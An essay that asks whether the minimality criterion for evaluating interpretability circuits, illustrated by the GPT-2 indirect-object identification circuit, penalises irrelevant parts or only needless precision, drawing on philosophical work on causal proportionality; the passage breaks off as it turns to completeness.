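# Minimality in circuit evaluation: whether it penalizes superfluous detail

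## Circuits, knockouts and the indirect-object example

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour from the workings of its internal parts. It usually does this by identifying a circuit, a small part of the network that researchers claim is responsible for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed three criteria for judging a proposed circuit. The circuit should perform the task as well as the whole network does (faithfulness), include everything the network uses for the task (completeness), and include nothing irrelevant to the task (minimality). Later work has largely kept these criteria. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also lists faithfulness and completeness, but has sparsity in place of minimality.

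The minimality criterion should keep needless detail out of an explanation. What it can exclude depends on what counts as a part of the network and what it means to remove a part.

### A transformer as a graph

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a transformer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

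For each token position, the model keeps a vector of several hundred numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

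The layers alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, then adds a transformed, weighted mixture of their vectors to the stream at the receiving position. A head "attends to" the positions it gives large weights. It computes the weights by matching a query vector from the receiving position against a key vector from each source position. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately, so only the heads carry information from one token to another. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

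Because everything passes through a sum, one can draw the model as a graph. The nodes are components, and an edge runs from one node to another if the second reads the first's output. Edges can skip layers, because a head in layer 9 reads a sum that still contains the output of a head in layer 2. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the researcher decides how finely to divide the network, and could equally use single neurons as nodes. A circuit is a subgraph of whichever graph the researcher has drawn. Wang and colleagues define a node as an attention head at one token position, and their circuit of 26 heads covers 1.1% of all pairs of heads and positions.

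### Knockouts

To find out what a circuit C does on its own, researchers run the whole model M but replace the output of every node outside C with a value that should carry no information about the task. They call this a knockout, or ablation. Three replacement values are common.

The simplest way to knock out a node is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later nodes rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant, and zeroing removes that average too.

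They instead replaced a node's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Averaging removes information that varies across the set and preserves information that stays constant, so the choice of set matters. Their task requires noticing that one name occurs twice. If they had averaged over sentences from the task itself, the knockout would have preserved the fact that a name was repeated. So they averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, in which no name repeats.

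The third option is to resample, inserting the value that the node takes on some other input. For example, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) suggests finding the parts that handle the landmark in "The Colosseum is in" by inserting values saved from a run on "The Louvre is in". Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling because zeros and means can put a network into states that no real input produces. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relays an example in which a node's outputs all lie on a circle and their mean is the centre, where no output falls.

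A knockout with resampled values tests only whether a component matters to the difference between two inputs, so a component that matters equally to both can look irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of". The swap reveals the components that distinguish the two politicians but misses any that only establish that the answer is a country.

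Knockouts also differ in how much they remove. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places every replacement value on a single scale. If a node's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, keeping the 3 is a dose of +1, replacing it with the neutral midpoint of 2 is a dose of 0, and replacing it with the 1 is a dose of −1. Setting the node to zero is a dose of −2, which goes past the false statement's value instead of just erasing the signal. For a pair with activations 3 and −3, zero would be neutral.

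### The indirect-object task

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. F(C) is the average logit difference when only the circuit C is running. For the full model, the average F(M) is 3.56. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The full model ranks the two names correctly 99.3% of the time.

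F compares only two names out of the whole vocabulary. The correct name receives 49% of the probability on average, and a circuit could spread the remainder over quite different words without changing F.

A simple procedure solves the task, and the authors propose that the circuit implements it:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
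3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They worked backwards from the logits to find the heads that carry this out. Using a technique called path patching, they replaced one head's output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, let the change reach only a chosen set of later components, and measured how much the logit difference fell. They first found the heads that write the answer, then the heads that influence those, and so on towards the input. The 26 heads fall into seven classes.

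| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Induction Heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to attend to "went", and signal that "John" is a repeat |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one directly, and signal the same thing |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | At the final "to", pick up the signal and steer the Name Movers away from "John" (S is for subject) |
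| Name Mover Heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Write the answer when the Name Movers are gone |

The S-Inhibition Heads pass on both the position where the repeated name first appeared and the name itself. By feeding in outputs from altered sentences, Wang and colleagues could invert or scramble each signal separately. The position signal had the larger effect. The logit difference was roughly 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where a signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when inverted, and a scrambled name signal counts as 0.

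The count of 26 includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running throughout, and the task depends on them. Knocking out every MLP layer after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the wrong name gets a higher logit than the correct one.

The Negative Name Movers are one of two classes that look odd in a circuit for getting the answer right, because they push against it. The original guess was that they help the model avoid overconfident predictions. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later traced the main role of one of them, head 7 in layer 10, across ordinary text. When earlier layers already predict a token that has appeared in the context, this head lowers that token's logit, which often corrects a mistaken repetition. In the indirect-object task, the token it lowers is the right answer.

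Wang and colleagues discovered the Backup Name Movers when they knocked out all three Name Movers and the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. From these they kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like Name Movers, and the others attend partly or mainly to the subject's name. More recently, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the Name Movers reduced a logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%, which is still far less than one would expect from losing the heads that write the answer.

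Researchers disagree about why this happens. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards redundancy, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same kind of compensation in models trained without it. The backups also account for only part of the recovery. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of it to the two Negative Name Movers, which have less to suppress once the Name Movers are knocked out. Ahmad and colleagues doubt that any heads switch on. Of the ten heads in the circuit that their intervention could reach, seven oppose the main signal at a fixed rate in the untouched model, so removing the signal also removes their opposition. The other three do not fit that pattern, so this account cannot yet fully replace the older one. It is consistent with the original study, though, in which some of the later backups already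 had a slight positive effect before the knockout. "Takes over only when the Name Movers are removed" is therefore best read as describing a change in the size of the backups' effect.

The backups make it hard to decide which parts matter, whatever the mechanism behind them. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and a part that does nothing can be indistinguishable under any score based on testing components one at a time in the intact model. The two can be told apart only after something else has been removed.

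Researchers still use the task as a test case, and recent results show that a circuit is specific to one trained network. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in their random starting point. All ten solved the task with 91 to 99% accuracy, but they differed in how many heads' outputs were enough to carry the answer at the last token. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs, and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set the search found had five heads.

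### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit C is faithful to the model M if |F(M) − F(C)|, the gap between their average logit differences, is small.

A circuit can have a small faithfulness gap and still omit a large part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a model contains two identical chains of nodes, C₁ and C₂, that share no parts. The chains run in parallel and an OR joins their results, so the model succeeds if either chain works. Suppose F is 3 on success and 0 on failure. C₁ alone scores 3, the same as the full model, so the faithfulness gap is zero. But an explanation that names only C₁ misses half of the mechanism, because the model uses both chains.

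Completeness detects this omission by knocking out the same nodes in the circuit and the model. For every subset K of the circuit's nodes, the difference |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where C∖K and M∖K are the circuit and the model with K knocked out. Faithfulness is the special case in which K is empty. If the proposed circuit is C₁ and K is all of it, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 3, so the difference of 3 reveals the omission. If the proposed circuit is C₁ and C₂ together, every knockout leaves the same working chains in the circuit and the model, so the difference is always zero.

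Testing every subset is impractical because twenty-six heads have about 67 million of them. Wang and colleagues instead drew subsets at random, knocked out whole classes of heads, and ran a greedy search for the subsets that did worst. Chen and colleagues use a quicker test, knocking the entire circuit out of the model to see whether the task fails. C₁ correctly fails this test, since the model still performs the task without it. Used alone, however, the test passes some circuits that it should reject. If the task depends on two nodes joined by AND, removing either one breaks it, so a circuit that contains only one of them passes even though it can't perform the task itself.

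Chen and colleagues trace most incompleteness to OR structures, and Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads in these terms. The comparison is imperfect because backups restore only part of what was lost, but it explains why searches miss them. Knocking out either side of an OR changes nothing if the other side is intact, so a search that rewards small circuits is likely to drop one of the two.

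A circuit can be faithful and complete and still contain nodes that the task never uses. The whole model, for example, is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit of itself. Minimality requires every node in the circuit to be necessary in at least one condition. That condition may include the earlier knockout of other nodes, since otherwise each chain in the OR example would look dispensable. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that many papers test only whether a set of components is sufficient, without claiming that it is the smallest such set.

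All three criteria operate on whole nodes, which a circuit either keeps or drops. But an explanation can also include too much detail about the nodes it keeps. For example, we could describe the four S-Inhibition Heads simply as turning attention away from the repeated name. We could also separate the position signal from the name signal and give the weight of each, or list each head's exact output on every test sentence. The circuit contains the same four heads in each case. Does a criterion that removes unnecessary nodes also remove unnecessary detail about the nodes that remain?

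## Two kinds of superfluous detail: irrelevant parts and needless precision

An explanation can contain too much in two ways. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck only at red targets, and one Tuesday it pecks at a scarlet one. If we explain this by saying that the target was red and the day was Tuesday, we have included an irrelevant part, because the day made no difference. If we say that the target was scarlet, we have been needlessly precise, because the colour mattered but any other shade of red would have had the same effect.

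The pigeon example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, who argued in 1992 that causes should be proportional to their effects, meaning that a cause should include enough detail and no more. Philosophers still disagree about how to state this requirement so that it rules out "scarlet", and some doubt that it should.

Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, separates two senses of "part" that come close to the distinction between irrelevant parts and needless precision. A hand is an extensive part of a body, and the body exceeds it in size. Drinking hemlock is an intensive part of guzzling hemlock, and the guzzling exceeds the drinking only in strength, since it takes up no more space or time. Dropping a node makes a circuit smaller. Describing a node's activity more coarsely leaves the circuit the same size and makes a weaker claim about it. (The match is not exact,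 because Yablo also counts "red" as an intensive part of "red and round".)

### Deleting a statement or weakening it

The two faults need different remedies. Rubenstein's survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* borrows an example in which a platform collapses under any weight above 1,000 kg, and someone puts 1,600 kg on it. We can write an explanation of the collapse as a list of statements from which it follows, and add an irrelevant one:

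- The load weighs 1,600 kg.
- The platform gives way under anything heavier than 1,000 kg.
- The load is green.

The collapse still follows from the other two statements if we delete the colour, but not if we delete the weight. A procedure that can only delete statements therefore removes the colour but keeps the figure of 1,600 kg. To remove the excess precision, we have to replace the first statement with a weaker one, that the load weighs more than 1,000 kg.

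In *Depth* (2008), Strevens builds a theory of explanation on this kind of weakening. He argues that if a system ends up in the same state whatever path it takes, an explanation of that state should leave out the path and give only enough about the system's dynamics to show that every path leads there. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he starts from any set of true statements that causally entails the event to be explained, then looks for the more abstract version that best combines generality, accuracy and cohesion (roughly, how well the cases it covers belong together).

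Suppose a node outputs 2, 3 or 5 on sentences where the model should answer "Mary" and −1 or −4 on the rest, and later nodes respond only to whether the number is positive. Knocking out the node, meaning deleting it, stops the model from doing the task, so the node belongs in the circuit. But the knockout gives no reason to prefer the description "this node is positive when the answer is Mary" to one that lists all five numbers.

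### Yablo's test for the right amount of detail

Yablo defines proportionality in terms of screening off. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. The target's being red screens off its being scarlet, because the pigeon would still have pecked if the target had been crimson, which is red but not scarlet.

A proportional cause must be both required and enough. It is required if no more general version of it screens it off. "Scarlet" is not required, because "red" screens it off. "Red" is required, because the pigeon would not have pecked at a target that was coloured but not red. A cause is enough if it screens off every more specific version of itself. "Coloured" is not enough, but "red" is, because the pigeon pecks at every shade of red.

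Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with a claim that fails the test. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo holds that the "red" claim is at least preferable, and more strongly that in this case it is true and the "scarlet" claim is false. Others think that both are true but "red" explains more. Rubenstein also describes a third view, that the extra detail is misleading in conversation because someone who mentions the suddenness of a bolt's snapping suggests that the suddenness mattered. The weaker views are enough to justify leaving needless precision out of circuit explanations, since a reader who sees a node's exact activations will assume that the exact values matter even if they don't.

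### Woodward's version

James Woodward adapted proportionality to interventionism, the view that one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is an idealised experiment that changes the cause directly and affects the outcome only through it. Knockouts are interventions in roughly this sense.

Interventionists describe causes and effects as variables, each with at least two possible values. The pigeon's behaviour has the values "pecks" and "doesn't peck". The target can be described with different variables, and most of the dispute is about which one to choose.

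"Scarlet" counts as a cause by the basic interventionist standard, because changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking. Woodward proposed two further conditions in 2010 to explain why "red" is better. An explanation should give accurate information about when each possible outcome would occur, and nothing more, so that different values of the cause go with different outcomes.

These conditions rule out two ways of being too specific. If the values are "scarlet" and "any other colour", the explanation wrongly implies that a crimson target would have stopped the pecking. If every shade has its own value, the explanation is accurate but separates crimson from scarlet, even though the pigeon treats them alike. "Red" and "any other colour" satisfy both conditions.

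Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, adds that changing a target to "not scarlet" is arguably an ambiguous intervention. The new color could be crimson, in which case the pigeon pecks, or cyan, in which case it doesn't. On a strict definition of causation, where every way of making the change must have the same result, a causal claim framed as "scarlet" versus "not scarlet" is false. On a looser definition, where one way is enough, the claim is true but uninformative. Woodward regards neither definition as more correct. Knocking out a node is similarly ambiguous, since its output can be replaced with zero, an average or a resampled value.

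### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that Woodward's conditions, taken literally, don't favor "red" over "scarlet", and that the natural way to strengthen them makes them much too strong.

She starts with a variable that has only two values, "scarlet" and "cyan". Scarlet goes with pecking and cyan with not pecking, so the variable is accurate and has no redundant values. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" meets both conditions equally well, so the conditions give no reason to prefer this coarser description.

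The trick works for nearly any event. You can describe the actual cause in as much detail as you like, and then choose as the alternative an equally detailed state that would have led to a different outcome. Such a state exists as long as the event depends on something that could have been otherwise. A test that compares a node's exact activation on one sentence with its exact activation on another has the same form.

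The scarlet–cyan variable does seem to leave out what the pigeon would do with a green target or a crimson one. So Franklin-Hall considers also requiring exhaustivity, which means that the values of the cause should cover all the circumstances that could lead to either outcome. This favours "red" over "scarlet", as intended.

The strengthened standard also favours an explanation coarser than "red". The pigeon might peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. A variable with the values "red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" and "none of these" covers more circumstances than colour does, and still has one value for each outcome.

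| Values of the cause | Accurate? | Free of redundant values? | Circumstances covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet / any other colour | No | Yes | All colours |
| One value for every shade | Yes | No | All colours |
| Scarlet / cyan | Yes | Yes | Two shades |
| Red / any other colour | Yes | Yes | All colours |
| Red, food, tickling or stimulation / none of these | Yes | Yes | Every listed way to get a peck |

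The problem is general because almost every event could have come about in several ways. Ecologists might explain a shortage of rabbits by saying that there were more foxes. Under the strengthened standard, they should instead say that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens. As the list grows, we learn less about what actually happened.

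Franklin-Hall also considers whether stability could favor "red" over the long list. Woodward values causal relationships that are stable, meaning that they hold under many different background conditions. Red targets cause pecking only if there is light and the pigeon's visual nerves are intact, while food might need enough moving air to carry its smell. For every item on the long list to work, all of these conditions must hold at once, so "red" is more stable and might be preferable overall.

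But we can write the conditions into the cause itself, so that it becomes "a red target in adequate light with working nerves, or food with moving air, and so on". This variable is accurate, covers every case and depends on no further conditions. However, citing it adds little to saying that the circumstances were the kind that make the pigeon peck. Franklin-Hall compares it with Molière's joke about explaining opium's effects by its "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep.

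Her argument covers only explanations that describe the same cause in more or less detail. She sets aside the choice between explaining a car's acceleration by the pressed pedal and explaining it by the engine parts that link the pedal to the acceleration. In that case, she says, interventionists will always favour the engine parts, because citing them lets us answer every question that citing the pedal does, as well as questions about what would happen if a part failed. Both choices arise in explaining neural networks. Describing one node's activity more finely resembles the move from "red" to "scarlet", while dividing a head into smaller nodes is more like citing the engine parts. The arguments about proportionality apply most directly to finer descriptions of a single node's activity.

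### How to stop before the explanation is empty

In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) replies that covering more circumstances doesn't always make an explanation more informative. For an interventionist, the point of explaining an outcome is to identify changes that would have prevented it.

If we know that the pigeon pecked because the target was red and not some other colour, we can infer that cyan would have prevented the peck, since cyan isn't red. Replacing "scarlet" with "red" therefore keeps all the information in the scarlet–cyan explanation, and adds that green would have prevented the peck and crimson would not.

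Moving from "red" to the long list does lose some information about what would have prevented the peck. If we know only that the pigeon saw red, or got food, or felt a tickle, we can't tell whether changing the colour alone would have prevented the peck, since the food may have caused it. We know only that ruling out every item on the list at once would have prevented it.

Blanchard traces the difference to how the added possibilities relate to the original ones. Crimson is an alternative to scarlet, because the target can't be both, whereas tickling can happen whether or not the target is red. His argument therefore supports merging values of one variable but counts against merging separate variables. By this reasoning, researchers should not merge two nodes into a single "one or the other was active" variable if they can knock them out independently.

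This seems to me the most useful reply for circuits, though it has a gap.

Rubenstein's companion survey, *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, points out that Blanchard's criterion could count many ordinary causes as disjunctive unless we add an account of which causes really are. Woodward replies by appealing to how scientists choose variables. They treat two factors as separate when they can manipulate each independently and the factors work through different pathways, as colour and tickling do. Rubenstein accepts that this gives the right answer for the pigeon but asks for a precise account of what makes two pathways different.

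Strevens uses cohesion for the same purpose. The cases that an explanation groups together should produce the effect through similar processes. If the pigeon's brain handled dark and light reds very differently, "dark red" might be the right description even though light red also led to pecking. The right level of detail would then depend on the mechanism as well as the behaviour. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, Induction Heads and Duplicate Token Heads both signal that a name is a repeat. An explanation of the signal alone could group them together, but they detect the repeat in different ways, so an explanation of the mechanism should probably keep them separate.

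### Is coarser always better?

Other philosophers question whether needless precision is a fault. Blanchard relays an example from Shapiro and Sober (2012) in which a variable Y depends on a variable X and is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is 3, Woodward's second condition implies that "Y is 6 because X is 3 or 22" is a better explanation than "Y is 6 because X is 3", which is hard to believe.

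Needless precision can also seem harmless in ordinary explanations. Rubenstein discusses the claims that Socrates died because he drank hemlock and that he died because he drank some poison. Any sufficiently deadly poison would have killed him, yet the claim about hemlock seems at least as good as the more general one.

Woodward gave up the second condition in response. Under his revised standard, variables are better the more fully they show how the outcome depends on its causes. The scarlet–cyan variable is still worse than "red" and "not red", since it omits most colours, but a variable with a value for every shade is now as good as "red" and "not red". Blanchard isn't convinced that the example justifies this change, and Rubenstein observes that the change seems to remove any preference for generality.

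Woodward has a practical reason for using coarse descriptions anyway. He thinks an explanation must actually show how the outcome depends on its causes. Fundamental physics may in principle determine stock prices, but nobody can write down the derivation, so there is no physical explanation to compete with the economists' explanations. This defence works less well for neural networks. Researchers can read every weight and activation in GPT-2 small and recompute its output exactly, so if this maximally detailed description is a poor explanation, the reason can't be that it is unavailable.

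Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance helps identify what that reason might be. A detail is conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if changing it makes no difference once we fix some coarser variable. The exact shade matters on its own, since changing scarlet to cyan stops the pecking, but changing the shade has no effect as long as the target stays red. The day of the week makes no difference whether or not we hold anything fixed.

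This gives a practical way to tell the two faults apart. Changing a part and seeing whether the behaviour changes tests whether that part is irrelevant. The test for needless precision is to hold the coarse description fixed while varying all the finer details. For a node, this could mean replacing its output with outputs it produces on other inputs, chosen so that the coarse value stays the same. Researchers use this kind of test in work on causal abstraction, which checks a simplified model of a network against the network itself. All such replacements have to leave the behaviour unchanged, since a few harmless ones show only that the coarse value can arise in more than one way.

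The same test can show that a description is too coarse. If we described the S-Inhibition Heads by their position signal alone, we could hold that signal fixed and scramble the name signal. Wang and colleagues' measurements imply that the logit difference would fall by about 1, so the description should include the name signal.

A standard designed to catch needless precision can miss irrelevant parts. Rubenstein considers the claim that the pigeon pecked because the target was red and black holes exist. Black holes exist in every situation we would normally compare, so the combined cause is present exactly when the red target is. It therefore predicts pecking just as well, and a standard based only on which causes go with which outcomes can't exclude it. Circuit researchers are better placed to detect irrelevant parts, since they can knock out one node and leave the others running.

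### Three questions for a criterion

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) bring this kind of assessment to interpretability with a framework of explanatory virtues, the qualities that make one explanation better than another. They draw these virtues, including simplicity, from several traditions in the philosophy of science, but leave a clear definition of simplicity to further research. The definition matters because counting parts and counting distinctions can give different answers about which account is simpler. An account that names 26 heads and gives each a one-line role has more parts but draws fewer distinctions than one that names three heads and lists their outputs on every test sentence.

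We can ask three questions of any criterion that is supposed to keep superfluous detail out:

1. **Does it exclude irrelevant parts?** Add a part that makes no difference to the behaviour, and check whether the explanation now fails or scores worse.
2. **Does it exclude needless precision?** Describe a relevant part more finely than the behaviour requires, and check again.
3. **Does it stop before the explanation becomes empty?** Keep merging causes until all that remains is "something happened that produces this behaviour", and check whether the criterion favours an earlier stage.

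## The minimality test in the indirect-object study

Wang and colleagues define minimality as a condition on each node separately. A circuit C is minimal if, for every node v in C, there is some set K of other nodes in C for which this score is large:

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

To compute the minimality score for v, we knock out K and measure the average logit difference, then knock out v as well and measure again. The score is the size of the change. K can be empty, in which case the test removes v from the intact circuit.

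The formula depends only on which nodes are present and how well the network then performs, not on how an explanation describes those nodes. The test therefore doesn't exclude needless precision in how a node is described. It doesn't favor vaguer descriptions either, so it can't lead to an empty explanation that way. (A circuit with no nodes passes trivially but fails on faithfulness.) Whether the test excludes irrelevant parts depends on K.

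### Why other nodes can go first

The model with two parallel chains, C₁ and C₂, scores 3 if either chain works and 0 if neither does. If K is empty, removing a node v from C₁ gives a minimality score of |3 − 3| = 0, and every other node would look equally unnecessary.

Now let K be the whole of C₂. Without K, the circuit still has C₁ and scores 3, and also removing v lowers the score to 0. The minimality score is 3, so v passes, and by symmetry every other node passes too.

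The Backup Name Mover Heads create the same problem in GPT-2 small. They have little effect while the Name Movers are working, so their contribution becomes visible only when K includes the Name Movers.

This makes the requirement on each node quite weak, because a node only has to matter after some knockout, which may put the network into a state that it never enters in ordinary use. According to *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a study of small sets of parameters that predict the next token from the current one alone, a parameter is relevant under this criterion if changing it affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the model. The test still excludes parts that are completely idle, because a head scores zero for every K if its output affects no later node.

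Completeness also involves removing a set K, but it requires the circuit and the model to agree for every K, whereas a node passes the minimality test if it scores high enough with at least one K. Each of the 26 heads has about 34 million possible sets K, so a low score with one of them doesn't prove that the head is unnecessary.

So adding nodes to a circuit can never make a passing node fail. Suppose v passes in C with some K, and we add nodes D to the circuit. If we also add D to K, knocking out D turns the larger circuit back into C, so v gets the same score as before. For the same reason, combining two minimal circuits gives another minimal circuit.

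A circuit can pass the minimality test without being the smallest that does the task, as a toy example by Niels and Iván shows. They wrote it for the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars research programme in 2023–24. In the example, node A does the first half of a task, and node B₁ does the second half while inhibiting a backup, B₂. If B₁ is removed, B₂ takes over. The circuits {A, B₁}, {A, B₂} and {A, B₁, B₂} all perform as well as the full model, and all three are minimal. The criterion therefore allows a circuit to include the backup but doesn't require it, and it doesn't rank the two smaller circuits above the larger one.

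### The scores of the 26 heads

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues list the K they used for each head and the logit difference before and after removing the head. The table below gives each change as a percentage of the full model's logit difference, 3.56. Heads are numbered by layer and position, both counted from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

| Class | What K contains | Score of each head |
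|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | The Name Movers to its left in this row | 9.9: 10.1%; 10.0: 9.8%; 9.6: 5.6% |
| Negative Name Mover | The other Negative Name Mover | 10.7: 26.4%; 11.10: 22.5% |
| S-Inhibition | The other three S-Inhibition Heads | 8.10: 21.6%; 7.9: 19.1%; 8.6: 17.4%; 7.3: 5.3% |
| Induction | The other three Induction Heads | 5.5: 32.3%; 6.9: 13.8% |
| Induction | Both Negative Name Movers | 5.9: 20.8%; 5.8: 6.7% |
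| Duplicate Token | The other two Duplicate Token Heads | 0.1: 36.5%; 0.10: 29.8%; 3.0: 12.6% |
| Previous Token | The other Previous Token Head | 4.11: 27.2%; 2.2: 12.4% |
| Backup Name Mover | The Name Movers and the backups to its left in this row | 10.10: 6.5%; 10.6: 6.5%; 10.2: 4.5%; 10.1: 3.4%; 11.2: 11.8%; 9.7: 3.9% |
| Backup Name Mover | All the other name movers, including backups and negatives | 11.9: 1.1%; 9.0: 1.1% |

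Head 9.9 is the only one tested with K empty. Removing it from the intact circuit lowers the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.26, a change of 0.36. For head 10.0, K contains 9.9, so the logit difference starts at 2.26 and falls to 1.91 when 10.0 is also removed.

Removing the three Name Movers leaves the circuit with a score of 2.11. Removing the first six backups as well, one after another, lowers the score to 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95 and 0.81. Each score therefore depends on the order of removal, and a different order would probably rank the backups differently.

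Backups 11.9 and 9.0 have the lowest scores. For both, K contains nearly everything else that writes names, so removing it leaves the circuit with a logit difference of 0.45. Also removing the head under test lowers the logit difference to 0.41. The change is about 1% of the full model's logit difference, in a circuit that has already lost most of its ability to do the task.

The listed values also show how much K matters for some of the other heads. If the intact circuit scores 2.62, removing 2.2 alone lowers the score by 0.34, to 2.28. Removing 2.2 after 4.11, the other Previous Token Head, lowers it by 0.44. Similarly, the effect of removing 10.7 grows from 0.65 to 0.94 if 11.10 is removed first. These heads partly compensate for each other, but they clearly matter in the intact circuit too. The results for the backup heads depend most on K.

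### What the absolute value lets through

Three heads pass because removing them improves performance. Removing 10.7 after 11.10 raises the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07, and removing 11.10 after 10.7 raises it from 3.27 to 4.07. Removing the third head, the Name Mover 9.6, after 9.9 and 10.0 raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, perhaps because backups in later layers more than make up for the loss.

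The formula takes the absolute value of the change, so a rise counts as evidence of necessity just as a fall does. In their prose, Wang and colleagues describe the test differently, as showing that a node can "significantly recover" performance after a knockout. If only a fall counted, these three heads would not pass the test with the K sets listed.

For the Negative Name Movers, the absolute value seems right. The circuit is supposed to explain why the model's logit difference is 3.56, and an account without the two heads that lower it would predict a higher number. But a passing score doesn't confirm the role assigned to a head. Although head 9.6 is supposed to raise the logit of the correct name, the evidence on which it passes suggests that it does the opposite. Backup 11.2 is also odd. In the untouched model it attends mostly to the subject and writes mostly in favour of the subject's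 name, which is the wrong answer. Yet removing it late in the sequence lowers the logit difference by 0.42, more than removing any other backup does.

### How many heads pass

The definition asks for a "high" score without saying how high. Wang and colleagues report that every head has an impact of at least 1% and call this nontrivial. With their K sets, the number of heads that pass falls quickly as the bar rises:

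| Minimum score | Heads that pass | Heads that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 | None |
| 5% | 21 | Five backups (10.2, 9.7, 10.1, 11.9, 9.0) |
| 10% | 15 | Seven backups, two Name Movers (10.0, 9.6), 7.3 and 5.8 |

The count at 10% is approximate. Heads 9.9 and 10.0 fall on opposite sides of that threshold, but their scores differ by only 0.01 in logit difference, which is within the rounding of the published values. At the bottom of the list, rounding means that a change of 0.04 could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 1.4%.

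Some of the heads that fail might pass with a different K. Heads 11.9 and 9.0 are good candidates, since each was included in the circuit for having a direct effect above 2% in the full model after the three Name Movers were removed. The K in the appendix also removes the other backups and the negative heads, which may hide some of that effect. Because the recount uses only the published sets, its count at each threshold is a lower limit on the number of heads that could pass.

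The baseline is also uncertain. When K is empty, F(C∖K) equals F(C), so the first entry in the appendix implies that the circuit scores 2.62, or 74% of the full model's score. In the main text, the faithfulness gap is 0.46, which puts the circuit at 3.10, or 87%. In the paper's abstract on the conference website, the circuit has 28 heads instead of 26, so it seems to have changed between versions, and the two baselines may come from different versions too.

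The discrepancy matters most for the Negative Name Movers. Without them, the circuit scores 4.07, which is 0.51 above the full model. If the intact circuit scores 2.62, which is 0.94 below the full model, dropping the two heads makes the circuit more faithful. If it scores 3.10, keeping them is probably better.

Raising the threshold to remove superfluous heads would risk removing heads that matter. Removing K helps when nodes are redundant, because a node's effect then grows as others are removed, but it doesn't help when many nodes each add a small, fixed amount. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found something close to this in three models with three to four billion parameters. The task was to label sentences using examples in the prompt. About twenty heads copy the class of each example sentence to the label that follows it. No single head accounts for more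 than 5% of the effect, but the top twenty together account for 64 to 92%. A threshold of 5% per head could exclude most of such a mechanism.

### Completeness brings in the backups

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that they call naive. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit. These are the three Name Movers, the four S-Inhibition Heads, both Previous Token Heads, two of the Induction Heads and two of the Duplicate Token Heads. The naive circuit has no backup or negative heads.

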